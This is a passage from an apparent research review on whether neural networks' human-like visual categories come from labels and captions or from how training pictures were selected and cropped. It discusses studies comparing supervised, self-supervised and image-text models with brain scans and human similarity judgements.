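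### Predicting brain responses

In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 models with human and monkey brains and found that models that were better at categorising were also more similar to the brain. This suggested that a network needed labels to resemble high-level visual cortex, but the study predates modern contrastive learning, and many of its models without labels used features that researchers had designed by hand.

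In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) compared closely matched versions of AlexNet trained on ImageNet's pictures, some with category names and some with a contrastive task. The contrastive task pulled the embeddings of five altered views of each picture towards their average and pushed them away from the embeddings of 4,096 recent pictures. The main label-supervised network was also trained on five views of each picture.

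The networks trained without names were much worse than the label-supervised network at recovering the categories. Konkle and Alvarez predicted the name of each picture by a vote among its 200 nearest neighbours. The networks trained without names scored 37.3%, the label-supervised network 58.8% and untrained networks 3.5%. This test favours the label-supervised network because it was trained on the same names.

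The difference disappeared in brain scans. Konkle and Alvarez fitted weights to predict the response at each brain site, then compared the predicted pattern of distances between objects with the measured pattern. The table shows the share of explainable variation that each kind of network accounted for.

| Pictures and brain region | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| Eight objects in five orientations: early visual areas | 88% | 82% |
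| Eight objects in five orientations: posterior object areas | 84% | 91% |
| Eight objects in five orientations: anterior object areas | 94% | 87% |
| 72 inanimate objects: early visual areas | 74% | 65% |
| 72 inanimate objects: posterior object areas | 47% | 41% |
| 72 inanimate objects: anterior object areas | 32% | 28% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the label-supervised networks never did significantly better than the self-supervised ones. Both kinds left most of the variation unexplained in the anterior areas for the inanimate objects, which require finer distinctions. Newer self-supervised networks with much higher classification accuracy didn't close this gap. Earlier work on the same scans had found that these areas follow judgements of shape more closely than judgements of meaning, so the gap may not be due to a lack of names.

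In *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result with two ResNet-50s from one laboratory, one trained with labels and the other trained without them using an improved version of SimCLR. The network trained with labels predicted responses slightly less well in several brain areas, including ones that respond to objects and faces. They also tested copies of the SimCLR network after further training on 1%, 10% or 100% of ImageNet's labels. The overall differences were small, although the copy trained on all the labels did relatively well. Only five people took part, and the test used 50 pictures.

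A network therefore doesn't seem to need names to predict responses in visual cortex about as well as current networks can. But the fitted weights may hide real differences between networks. When Konkle and Alvarez repeated the comparison with ordinary RSA, which fits no weights, the label-supervised network matched the anterior areas better for the objects in different orientations. The other main results held. In that one case, the embeddings of the network trained without names evidently contained the relevant information, but their arrangement didn't reflect it.

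In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) raise the same worry about brain prediction in general. They made controlled comparisons among 224 models and found that many predicted brain responses about equally well despite clear differences in how they represented pictures. They suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

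Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer another explanation. They found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a set of dimensions, and that these dimensions match the brain best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If so few dimensions produce most of the similarity score, anything captions add outside them will hardly change it. The shared dimensions also support the world account, although people chose the training pictures for most such networks.

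Models trained on captions have matched the brain better than models trained on names in some comparisons. According to *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Wang and colleagues found that CLIP fitted visual cortex better than AlexNet. This is weak evidence for an effect of words, because CLIP also had a newer design and was trained on hundreds of times as many pictures.

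The choice of training pictures made little difference to how well the network predicted brain responses. Konkle and Alvarez retrained their contrastive network on scenes, on faces, on a different set of object pictures and on mixtures. The correlation with the brain changed by less than 0.044 on average, and only the network trained on faces alone clearly failed. This counts somewhat against the selection account, but a measure that barely distinguishes networks trained with names from those trained without them may be equally insensitive to the choice of pictures.

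### Predicting how pictures make people feel

The SLIP models allow a closer comparison than CLIP and DINO do, because the methods with and without captions are both contrastive. Researchers at Facebook trained vision transformers of three sizes on YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned pictures. At each size, they trained one network with SimCLR, which uses only the pictures, one with CLIP, which also uses the captions, and one with SLIP, which combines the two methods.

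In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) used these networks to predict people's emotional responses to pictures. People had rated photographs and artworks for beauty, and had also rated some of the photographs for how pleasant and arousing they were. Conwell and colleagues fitted weights to predict the average ratings from each network's embeddings, then calculated what share of the explainable variation the predictions captured.

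OpenAI's best CLIP model captured 87% of it, while the best network trained without captions captured 73%. The gap was much smaller when the networks trained on the same pictures. CLIP's method beat SimCLR's, which uses no captions, by 4.1 percentage points in the small network and 4.6 in the large one, with no significant difference in the medium one. Most of the original 14-point gap therefore probably comes from something other than captions, such as the number and variety of OpenAI's pictures.

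Combining captions and augmentations beat either method alone at every network size. In the large network, the combination scored 12.1 points higher than CLIP. A network evidently learns partly different things from captions and augmentations, so the word and selection accounts could both be right. But the combined network also learned two tasks from each picture, and some of its advantage may come from the extra training. The paper reports that OpenAI's CLIP scored another 12.1 points above the combined network of the same size. It gives the same figure and margin of error for both gaps, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

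Even the small effect of captions may not reflect better categories. Conwell and colleagues point out that people write captions like "a beautiful sunset", which can teach a network about beauty directly. Category names rarely contain that information, and training with them gave no advantage. Across the ImageNet networks, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.685 with names and 0.688 without.

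Networks trained with names did better when compared with weaker alternatives. Conwell and colleagues also tested 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same 4.5 million pictures of indoor scenes but for different tasks, such as estimating depth, finding edges or reconstructing the picture. The two that learned to recognise objects and scenes predicted the ratings best. So whether names seem to matter depends heavily on what the network without names learned to do.

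### Adding captions to a trained network

Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, looked at individual units inside a network. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet's labels and trained it further, both to name each picture and to predict the text embedding of a caption generated by the program BLIP-2. Its accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 76.13% to 76.12%.

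Lu and Wang then showed both networks faces, bodies, places, written words and scrambled pictures. They called a unit selective for faces if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other kinds. In a late layer, the share of units selective for faces rose from 2.0% without captions to 7.0% with them, and the share selective for places rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. But each selective unit preferred its category less strongly.

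More units can pass the statistical test for a preference even when their preferences are weaker. A unit that responds with 10 to faces and 8 to everything else has a weaker preference than one that responds with 10 and 5, but it can still pass if it responds very consistently. Captions may therefore have made responses within each category more alike, as one would expect if sharing a caption makes the responses to two pictures more similar.

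OpenAI's CLIP showed the same pattern, which suggests that it isn't limited to machine-written captions. But Lu and Wang didn't train the original network any further, so some of the change might have come from the extra training rather than the captions. They also didn't compare either network with people, so the result shows that captions can reorganise a network without changing its accuracy, but not that they make its organisation more like that of people.

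### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on how fine the distinctions in a test are. Suppose that differences between broad groups account for 90% of the reliable variation in a brain area's responses to a mixed set of objects, and finer differences account for the rest. A network that distinguishes only the broad groups can predict the responses with a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95. But the same network would perform at chance on a test of identifying car models, because every picture shows a car. If captions mainly help networks make finer distinctions, they could greatly improve results on the car test while barely changing the brain score.

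Captions also seem to help most when they contain the distinction being tested, as they may for car models and beauty. This would explain why networks trained with and without captions do equally well on broad classes, which look different enough to separate without captions. If so, the effect of words on human-likeness depends on what people write about, and they write far more about a car's make than about the shape of its door handles.

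A more direct test of human-likeness would score matched networks on similarity judgements. Liu and colleagues used named categories and questions, and Conwell and colleagues used ratings of single pictures, but neither compared similarities between things in their networks with the similarities people see. Researchers could do this without new training by running the nine existing SLIP networks on the THINGS odd-one-out answers and computing their matching rates. If CLIP's method matched many more objects than SimCLR's, that would be much stronger evidence that fine structure comes from words than Takahashi and colleagues could get from models trained on different pictures.

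### More pictures instead of captions

Ten or fifteen million pictures is a small collection by current standards, and captions might have a different effect at larger scales. Liu and colleagues cite *Scaling language-free visual representation learning* (Fan and colleagues, 2025), which expanded DINO and CLIP to 7 billion parameters and 8 billion training examples. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) write that visual representations trained without language now match those trained with it.

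If that is right, captions may mostly reduce the amount of data a network needs. A network can learn at once from the caption "labrador" which features go together, and a network without captions might learn the same thing from many more pictures of labradors. But matching overall scores wouldn't show that the two kinds of network have the same fine structure. Liu and colleagues' two networks were within a point of each other on ImageNet but 20 points apart on cars.

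## Experiments that change the labels or add human judgements

If networks get their categories from words, relabelling the same pictures should produce new categories. *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (2018) describes a similar effect in people: learning a category makes its members look more alike and less like members of other categories. Naming also helps infants form categories, and Xie and Alanwar report that adults find an object faster after saying its name aloud, although a poorly fitting name slows them down.

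Similarities can also match names without being caused by them. Two hues on either side of a colour boundary look more different than two equally distant hues within one colour, but the 2018 paper attributes this to innate colour detectors, not to language. Experiments on networks can avoid this ambiguity by changing only the names.

### "Dog" instead of "Dalmatian"

In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) used one network design to compare two sets of names for ImageNet's pictures. The first was the usual thousand names, many as specific as "Dalmatian". The second was 308 basic-level names such as "dog", which children tend to learn first. The researchers then compared the networks with people's similarity ratings for all 7,140 pairs of 120 pictures.

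| Names used in training | Variation in ratings explained | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 38% | 0.62 |
| Basic | 57% | 0.75 |
| Specific first, then tuned with basic | 57% | 0.75 |
| Basic first, then tuned with specific | 41% | 0.64 |

The network trained on basic names also formed a clear hierarchy with three main branches: dogs, other natural things and artificial things. Dogs probably had their own branch because they appear in over 10% of ImageNet's pictures. None of the 308 names marks the division between natural and artificial things, so the network must have learned it from the pictures or from how the names were distributed across them. The network trained on specific names had no clear hierarchy, and its dogs fell into several separate clusters.

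A case with three classes shows why broader names might help. Suppose a network learns to name Dalmatians, poodles and lorries. Every embedding has length 1, and the network can put each picture wherever the loss is lowest. With three separate names, the loss is lowest when the classes are as far apart as possible, at 120° to each other, so Dalmatians are no closer to poodles than to lorries. If both breeds are named "dog", the loss is lowest when all the dogs are at one point and the lorries are directly opposite.

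| Names | Cosine of Dalmatian and poodle | Cosine of either dog and lorry |
|---|---|---|
| "Dalmatian", "poodle", "lorry" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "Dog", "lorry" | 1 | −1 |
| Both sets, if the breeds end up 60° apart | 0.5 | −0.87 |

People would pick the lorry as the odd one out, which fits the second and third rows. But the second row also removes every difference between a Dalmatian and a poodle, which people can see. Names at both levels can preserve the distinction between the breeds while still grouping the dogs together.

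Real networks don't reach these extremes, because dogs share features that lorries lack. Peterson and colleagues tested this with a task from research on word learning, in which people see a Dalmatian called a "dax" and decide which other animals are daxes. People often include other breeds of dog. Every network did so to some extent, though the one trained only on specific names did so extremely weakly. Peterson and colleagues attribute this weak tendency to visual similarities in the pictures.

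The gap between 38% and 57% may overstate the effect of the names. Peterson and colleagues trained the basic-name network themselves but downloaded the specific-name one, so the two may also have differed in other settings. They also report that a different network, trained only on specific names, had earlier matched the ratings about as well as their basic-name network, so basic names are not necessary for a good match.

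The network that learned specific names first is more informative, because it started as the downloaded network. Tuning changed only its last block of layers, yet the share of variation explained rose from 38% to 57%. Names can apparently rearrange a network's categories without changing most of the features it computes. However, SimCLR and DINO form broad human-like groups without names, so labels may be adjusting an arrangement that already exists for other reasons rather than creating it.

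### Broader names and meaningless ones

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, tested names one level broader than basic ones like "dog". They chose 30 basic categories that belong to ten broad ones, such as mammals, fruits and vehicles. They trained small networks of the same design on the same pictures, using the basic names, the broad names, or one set followed by the other.

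Fifty-one people picked the odd one out from triplets of these objects. When two of the three shared a broad category, as in a lemon, an orange and a minivan, networks that had learned broad names agreed with people about 90% of the time. The network trained only on basic names reached 87%, and the best possible score was 92%. It is unsurprising that the networks trained on broad names did better, because two of the objects have the same broad name and the third has a different one.

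In the other triplets, the broad names don't indicate which two items belong together. When all three broad names differed, as with an orangutan, a minivan and a lemon, the network trained only on broad names agreed with people 63% of the time, compared with 59% for the network trained only on basic names. When all three were the same, as with three fruits, the figures were 59% and 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A linear classifier fitted to the broad-name network's embeddings could tell the 30 basic categories apart with 80% accuracy, compared with 87% for the network that had learned their names. The broad-name network evidently learned many distinctions from the pictures that its labels left out.

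The ranking was different when Ahn and colleagues used RSA to compare the networks with brain scans of three people. The average correlation was 0.42 for networks trained on broad names only, 0.50 for basic names only and 0.54 for broad names followed by basic ones. Only the difference between 0.42 and 0.54 was significant. Training on broad names alone therefore helped the networks match deliberate judgements but not visual cortex.

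Ahn and colleagues also grouped the 30 categories at random into broad categories that no language has, so that a flute, a lemon and a lion might share a label. They trained a network on these labels before teaching it the real basic names. It recognised distorted pictures and matched the brain scans very well, sometimes about as well as the network that had started with real broad categories. On these measures, much of the benefit seems to come from starting with a coarse task, whether or not the categories make sense. This fits Mehta and Bonner's finding that a few broad classes made without human labelling can improve agreement with people.

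This is weaker evidence about human groupings, because the network learned real names in the second stage and the reported results don't include the odd-one-out task. A more direct test would stop training after the meaningless labels. If those labels put a lion and a lemon in the same class, and the network still chose the lion as the odd one out from a lion, a lemon and an orange, the similarity between the two fruits would have outweighed the shared label.

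Even a clear advantage for meaningful labels would be hard to interpret. Mammals share fur, limbs and faces, so a network can learn "mammal" from a few common features. To learn a category containing flutes, lemons and lions, it has to learn three unrelated appearances. A network might learn faster from meaningful labels because they match similarities that exist in the world, so both the word and world accounts could explain the advantage.

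Labels should matter most when members of a category look different. In a small simulation, *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* found that a network trained without labels grouped mammals together and furniture together, but also grouped a plane, a bicycle and an eagle, which all had a pair of long, thin protrusions (wings or handlebars). *Influence of language on perception and concept formation* reports that labels in a model based on the brain made members of a category more similar and different categories less similar. The effect was moderate for concrete categories but very large for abstract ones, whose members have only a loose family resemblance.

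Ahn and colleagues also compared their networks with SimCLR. A large SimCLR network trained on all of ImageNet coped with most distortions better than their label-supervised networks. When they trained SimCLR on a smaller scale to match their own networks, it did far worse. Names may therefore help most when a network is small or has few pictures to learn from, which would fit the idea that names mainly speed up learning.

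### Categories taken from everyday speech

ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog but no category for people. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures meant to be closer to human concerns. Its 565 basic-level categories were chosen from nouns that people rate as concrete and that appear often in 51 million words of American film and television subtitles. They include "man", "woman" and "child".

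Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies each of AlexNet and a new network, vNet, on ecoset, and another ten of each on ImageNet. They used RSA, without fitting any weights, to compare the networks with people. In high-level visual cortex, the final layers of the ecoset-trained networks explained more of the explainable variation than those of the ImageNet-trained networks, by up to 17 percentage points in one set of scans and up to 12 in another. For how people arranged images by similarity, the gain was 6.8 points for AlexNet and 5.7 for vNet. They call the benefits modest.

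The improvement remained when they trained vNet on smaller versions of the two collections with equal numbers of pictures and categories. But only 12.7% of ecoset's pictures also appear in ImageNet, so the gain could come from the names or from the pictures. Peterson and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the names on one set of pictures.

The benefit was greatest for animals and people, even though a smaller share of ecoset's pictures show living creatures (19%, compared with 39% in ImageNet). This favours the names as an explanation, because having more pictures of animals can't account for the result. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that the choice of categories and the use of basic-level names may both have contributed. The selection of pictures could still matter, because adding categories for people also adds photographs in which people are the subject. The share of units in AlexNet's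 deepest layer that respond selectively to faces rose from 9.3% to 12.2%, although no category was called "face".

The gains don't extend to every test. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* examined objects that look like animals. People tend to represent these as closer to animals than ordinary objects are. The researchers had expected more natural training categories to produce the same bias in AlexNet, but the pattern of distances in the version trained on ecoset was strikingly similar to that in the version trained on ImageNet.

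### Captions in different languages

Researchers can change the words while keeping the pictures the same by comparing captions in different languages. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, compared captions of about 3,600 pictures in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They translated all the captions into English to compare what people had mentioned rather than their grammar or vocabulary.

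A set of captions from three languages mentioned an average of 4.35 different objects per picture, compared with 2.98 for a set from one language. Because the baseline was a set of captions from a single language, differences between individual writers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. On average, two languages shared 63% of objects but only 40% of the relations between objects. The objects missing from English captions were often in the background or were parts of other objects.

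Ye and colleagues then tuned copies of a captioning model, each on captions from one language. Each copy did best on new captions from its own language. The score measured overlap in the objects, properties and relations mentioned. In a test with machine-written captions, the copy tuned on English scored 0.271 on English captions and 0.218 on Chinese ones, while the copy tuned on Chinese scored 0.199 on English captions and 0.247 on Chinese ones. Training on human captions produced the same pattern.

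A model can clearly pick up what speakers of a language tend to mention, but this could change how it describes pictures without changing which pictures it treats as similar. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) shows that differences between languages can arise entirely on the text side. It used the same image encoder with text in 13 languages, and the system was worse at locating the concepts named in the text when that text was in Arabic, Basque or Luxembourgish.

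*Chinese CLIP* (2022) reports that a model trained on Chinese captions beat the original CLIP at naming pictures in several collections, including the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10. This measures how well a model names pictures, not how it groups them. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) argues that English training text biases models towards the details English speakers notice and the names they normally use. It mentions the koto, a Japanese stringed instrument, as something this bias might affect. The argument is plausible, but it still needs to be tested by measuring the embeddings.

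None of these studies tests whether image encoders trained in different languages group the same pictures differently. Researchers could train two encoders on the same pictures, one with captions by Japanese speakers and the other with captions by English speakers, then compare both encoders with odd-one-out choices from each group of speakers. The word account predicts that each encoder would agree best with speakers of its own language. Earlier work cited by Ye and colleagues found that Americans tend to describe the main object and Japanese people the relations between objects. An encoder trained on Japanese captions might therefore give more weight to the ground in the example of dogs and wolves, but we can't infer that from the captions alone.

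### Training on human judgements

Labels influence similarity only indirectly. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained networks on similarity itself. Collecting millions of extra human judgements would have been expensive, so they built a "teacher" model to imitate people. They took SigLIP, a large image-text model, and fitted a linear reweighting to the odd-one-out answers from THINGS, accounting for how uncertain people were about each triplet. The teacher matched 61.7% of held-back answers, close to the ceiling of 66.7%.

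They used the teacher to sort ImageNet's pictures into broad clusters and drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability to each possible pair. They then trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities by lowering

$$\ell = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p\log\frac{p}{q}$$

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's.

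Given a lizard, a dog and a fern, a student might assign 70% to the lizard and fern because both are green, 20% to the lizard and dog, and 10% to the dog and fern. If the teacher assigns these pairs 15%, 80% and 5%, the loss is about 0.84. The loss falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, which requires moving the lizard closer to the dog. Another penalty discourages large changes to the student's weights, so that the student keeps most of what it has already learned. In one of the actual students, lizards started close to some plants and fruits and ended up among the animals.

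Agreement on THINGS rose by between 21% and 74% of its starting value, depending on the student model. Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected a new set of odd-one-out answers, called Levels, from 473 people to test different kinds of distinction separately.

| What the triplets test | Students before | Students after | One person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| How broad categories relate to each other | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
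| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Where one category ends and another begins | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Some students scored above the human figure because a network that predicts the majority's choice can match it more often than an individual does. The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. Before the training, their uncertainty on triplets from different broad categories had almost no correlation with how long people took to answer, but afterwards the correlation was about 0.5.

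Before this training, a label-supervised network scored 36% on relations between broad categories, barely better than guessing, which complicates the idea that networks get coarse structure easily and fine structure from words. The same type of network was very good at finding category boundaries, so it could separate animals from vehicles without representing how the groups relate as people do. Training on category names would be expected to produce roughly this result, because its loss treats all wrong names alike.

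Networks trained without words had the best starting scores for both broad relations (DINOv2, 57%) and fine distinctions (the original DINO, 63%, against a ceiling of 66%). Takahashi and colleagues' failure to match individual objects in SimCLR and SEER may therefore be due more to those networks than to wordless training in general. But the tests differ, since matching depends on an object's distances to hundreds of others, while each Levels question involves three pictures. Label-supervised and contrastive image-text models did better than the DINO models at category boundaries, where names should help most.

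Training on more language or more natural categories did not remove the problem. Two Gemini models of the time, trained on both text and pictures, scored about the same on Levels as the better image networks, or slightly higher, but well below the student models trained on human-like judgements. Networks trained on ecoset did badly, even though its categories have basic-level names.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the training had practical benefits. They gave four networks a single labelled example of each category in ten collections of pictures, including birds, flowers and scenes. The training improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases, and raised DINOv2's accuracy on pets to 2.7 times its previous level. This makes sense if one picture of a lizard has to stand for all animals, because that works only when the network represents other animals as similar to the lizard. The training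 also helped when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as new breeds of dog. It raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of photographs that networks usually misclassify.

Human judgements can therefore reshape a network and make it more useful, but they don't explain why its categories already resembled human ones. DINOv2 scored 57% on broad relations without training on captions or odd-one-out answers.

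Some of the practical gain may also come from copying SigLIP, itself a powerful model, rather than from the human answers used to adjust it. Muttenthaler and colleagues partly addressed this for similarity judgements by showing that when a student and an unaligned baseline disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the student. Few-shot learning results are also hard to interpret because people defined the categories in the test collections. A network that groups things more as people do should need fewer examples to learn those categories, whether they reflect divisions in the world or only human naming habits.

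## Human choices that remain in pictures without labels

DINOv2, which was trained without captions, did well on broad relations in the Levels test, but it learned from pictures that people had taken and other people had selected. A photograph of a dog on a beach usually exists because somebody wanted a picture of the dog. That person put the dog near the middle, threw away the shots where it ran out of frame, and posted one of the rest. Later a researcher's program kept the picture for training, and an augmentation routine cut it into crops. The selection account depends on how much these steps matter.

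### From web searches and Instagram to a training set

ImageNet's makers took nouns from WordNet, entered them into image search engines, and paid online workers to check that each picture showed the thing named. SimCLR and the original DINO were trained on these pictures without the nouns, but every picture had passed this check.

DINOv3 is a better test, because most of its pictures didn't come from a list of nouns. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, which the platform had already moderated. Their program grouped the pictures by their DINOv2 embeddings into 200 million small clusters, then grouped those into larger ones until there were 25,000. Sampling evenly across the clusters left 1.689 billion pictures.

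Suppose one cluster holds a million selfies and another holds ten thousand pictures of herons. Random sampling would take a hundred selfies for every heron, while sampling evenly across clusters would take roughly as many of each. This partly corrects for people photographing some subjects more than others. But the clusters depend on which pictures DINOv2 represents as similar, and DINOv2 had learned from a curated collection.

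Siméoni and colleagues also searched the Instagram pool for pictures that resembled those in "seed" collections, to cover subjects that matter for common uses of the network. Finally, they added public collections, including street views, ImageNet and a larger version of it.

ImageNet influenced DINOv3 far more than its size suggests, because one training batch in ten contained only ImageNet pictures. The main stage of training used a million batches of 4,096 pictures, so the network saw each ImageNet picture more than 300 times. The other batches could have shown each of the 1.689 billion Instagram pictures little more than twice on average. The list of nouns behind ImageNet therefore affected the training considerably, although the network never received a noun as a label.

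To measure the effect of curation, Siméoni and colleagues did shorter training runs on different versions of the data. The scores for names come from a linear classifier on ImageNet. ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and iNaturalist contains species. The last test is to find other pictures of the same Paris landmark.

| Training pictures | ImageNet names | ObjectNet | Species | Paris landmarks |
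|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Instagram pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Even sampling across clusters | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Pictures similar to seed collections | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Curation added only 2 or 3 points for everyday objects, but 17 for species and 23 for landmarks. The reason may simply be that people seldom post pictures of some subjects, such as beetles. Sampling alone, without any seed collections, raised the score for species by 11 points, so much of the gain probably came from including more pictures of rarer subjects.

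These results are evidence against the idea that a curator's choices create the categories of everyday objects. They are weaker evidence against a role for photographers' choices, because people took and posted every picture in the raw pool. They also measure how well a classifier can recover names, not whether the network's similarities match human ones.

### Words inside the pictures

Pictures on Instagram often include writing on shop signs, packaging and posters, or in jokes. A network trained on these pictures without captions is still exposed to words, if only as shapes. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a network learns how the meanings of words are related.

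They printed 1,481 words and names, along with 80 made-up words, on 96 photographs that had no writing of their own. The font, size, colour and position varied from photograph to photograph but were the same for every word. For each picture with a word they made a control picture, in which a scrambled patch of the same size and colour replaced the letters. They then averaged the difference between the two embeddings:

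$$\hat\tau_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\left[f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde w_s)\right]$$

Here f is the embedding, x_s ⊕ w is photograph s with word w printed on it, and w̃_s is the scrambled patch. Subtracting the control removes most of the photograph's effect. Gjølbye and colleagues also subtracted the average over the whole vocabulary, which left one direction for each word, and compared these directions by cosine similarity.

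The main risk in this design is that words with similar spellings look alike. Even an untrained network often placed words that differed by one letter close together. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore chose related pairs that shared barely more letters than random pairs of the same length, and they balanced the categories of nouns across groups of similarly spelled words. The table shows how often a country's ten nearest neighbours in the vocabulary included its capital, and how often a word's ten nearest included its synonym. The last column gives the share of a noun's ten nearest nouns that belonged to the noun's own category, out of six categories such as animals and food.

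| Network | Capital | Synonym | Nouns of the same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| DINOv3-H, a smaller version | 60% | 6% | 27% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| CLIP | 55% | 20% | 30% |
| Untrained network | 2% | 1% | 18% |
| Qwen3 (8B), a text model | 97% | 74% | 71% |
| Chance | 0.6% | 0.6% | 16% |

The nearest word to "petrol" was "gasoline" in DINOv3-H and "patrol" in DINOv2. The two large DINOv3 networks did about as well as CLIP on capitals and categories, although they were not trained on captions as CLIP was. All the image networks were poor at synonyms compared with text models.

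The printed words also matched pictures of the things they name. Gjølbye and colleagues took 200 of ImageNet's category names and compared each word's direction with the average embedding of the photographs in each of the thousand categories, after subtracting the overall average. In DINOv3-H, the right category was the closest match for at least half of the names. The average cosine between a word and its category was 0.234, and it was still 0.230 when they left out photographs containing writing. The 7-billion-parameter network did much worse, even though DINOv3-H was trained to imitate it, and they couldn't explain why.

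A network trained only on images may still be trained on words, because images can contain text. It is unclear how such a network learns what the words mean. It could learn that "tiger" goes with tigers from signs at zoos, which would be learning from the scene around the word. It could also learn that "Germany" goes with "Berlin" from posters and maps that show both words, which would be learning language from language.

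This makes it harder to interpret the finding that DINOv3 shares broad neighbourhoods with language models, since some of the agreement may come from writing in the pictures. But such writing probably doesn't explain broad human-like groups in general, because DINOv2 did well on broad relations even though all three of its networks did about as badly as the untrained one on capitals, synonyms and categories. Web-DINO, from Fan and colleagues' work on scaling without language, also failed to group words by meaning. Retraining DINOv3 with all the writing in its training pictures blurred would show how much that writing contributes.

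Gjølbye and colleagues also trained ten of the networks further on captioned pictures in which no writing had been detected. With only four photographs per word, DINOv3-H's score on synonyms rose from about 2% to 11%, while the other networks' scores changed little. Captions may therefore have made existing relations between words easier to detect, although the network could also have learned new ones.

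### What crops and colour changes favour

DINOv3 learns from two large crops and eight small crops of each picture. Cropping encourages the model to ignore an object's position and size, flipping does the same for left-right orientation, and colour distortion does it for hue.

Everyday nouns mostly ignore the differences that augmentations remove. The word "dog" applies wherever the dog is in the picture, and red and blue cars are both called cars. Other human distinctions depend on those differences. Colour helps to separate lemons from limes and ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and flipping a picture turns a left shoe into a right one. Standard augmentations should therefore favour categories named by common nouns over categories such as ripe things or left-handed tools.

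Researchers often judge augmentations by how well the network can then name ImageNet's pictures. For example, Chen and colleagues' stronger colour distortion improved SimCLR on that test. Human labels can therefore influence a network that never receives them, because researchers use the test results to decide which version of the training to keep.

The effect of cropping also depends on where the photographer placed the subject. A randomly placed crop half as wide and half as high as the picture always includes the picture's centre. It includes a point a tenth of the way in from the left and from the bottom only 4% of the time, because the crop has to be in the leftmost fifth of its possible positions and also in the lowest fifth. Two independent crops always both include the centre, but they both include the point near the corner only about once in 600 attempts.

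Contrastive training strengthens the features that two views of a picture share. Both views will usually contain some of the dog if it is in the middle, but they will mostly share the grass if it is near a corner. The same augmentation could therefore strengthen features of the animal in a collection where dogs are usually centred (a larger α in the earlier example) and features of the ground in one where they are usually near a corner (a larger β). The difference is less extreme in practice because real dogs are larger than points and real crops vary in size.

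### Less carefully framed pictures

A camera worn on the head removes the photographer's careful framing. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, used Ego4D, more than 3,600 hours of video from cameras worn by 931 people. They trained one set of contrastive networks on whole frames. For another set, they cropped the frames to a square around the wearer's point of gaze and matched each crop with one from a few seconds earlier or later. An eye-tracker recorded gaze for 45 hours of the video, and a program estimated it for the rest.

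The table gives the average accuracy of linear classifiers fitted to each network's embeddings. "Fine distinctions" include telling apart car models or flower species, and "individual objects" means recognising the same object in a new position or against a new background.

| Test | ResNet-50, whole frames | ResNet-50, gaze and time | Vision transformer, whole frames | Vision transformer, gaze and time |
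|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 45.7% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| Fine distinctions | 33.8% | 38.4% | 50.6% | 51.6% |
| Individual objects | 59.0% | 67.0% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Scenes | 43.0% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 39.8% |

Putting an object in the middle barely changed how well the networks separated named categories. It helped much more with recognising individual objects, but the vision transformer became worse at recognising scenes. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed either the object or the background from test pictures, networks trained on medium-sized gaze crops relied more on the object and less on the background than those trained on larger crops, as expected from the example of the two crops. Very small crops had the opposite effect, presumably because they often cut off part of the object.

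Cropping each frame around the wearer's gaze made little difference compared with cropping the middle, where the head pointed. ResNet-50 scored 46.9% on categories with the gaze crops and 46.6% with the middle crops. People turn their heads towards what interests them, so a head camera's pictures still reflect some human choices, even when nobody is composing them.

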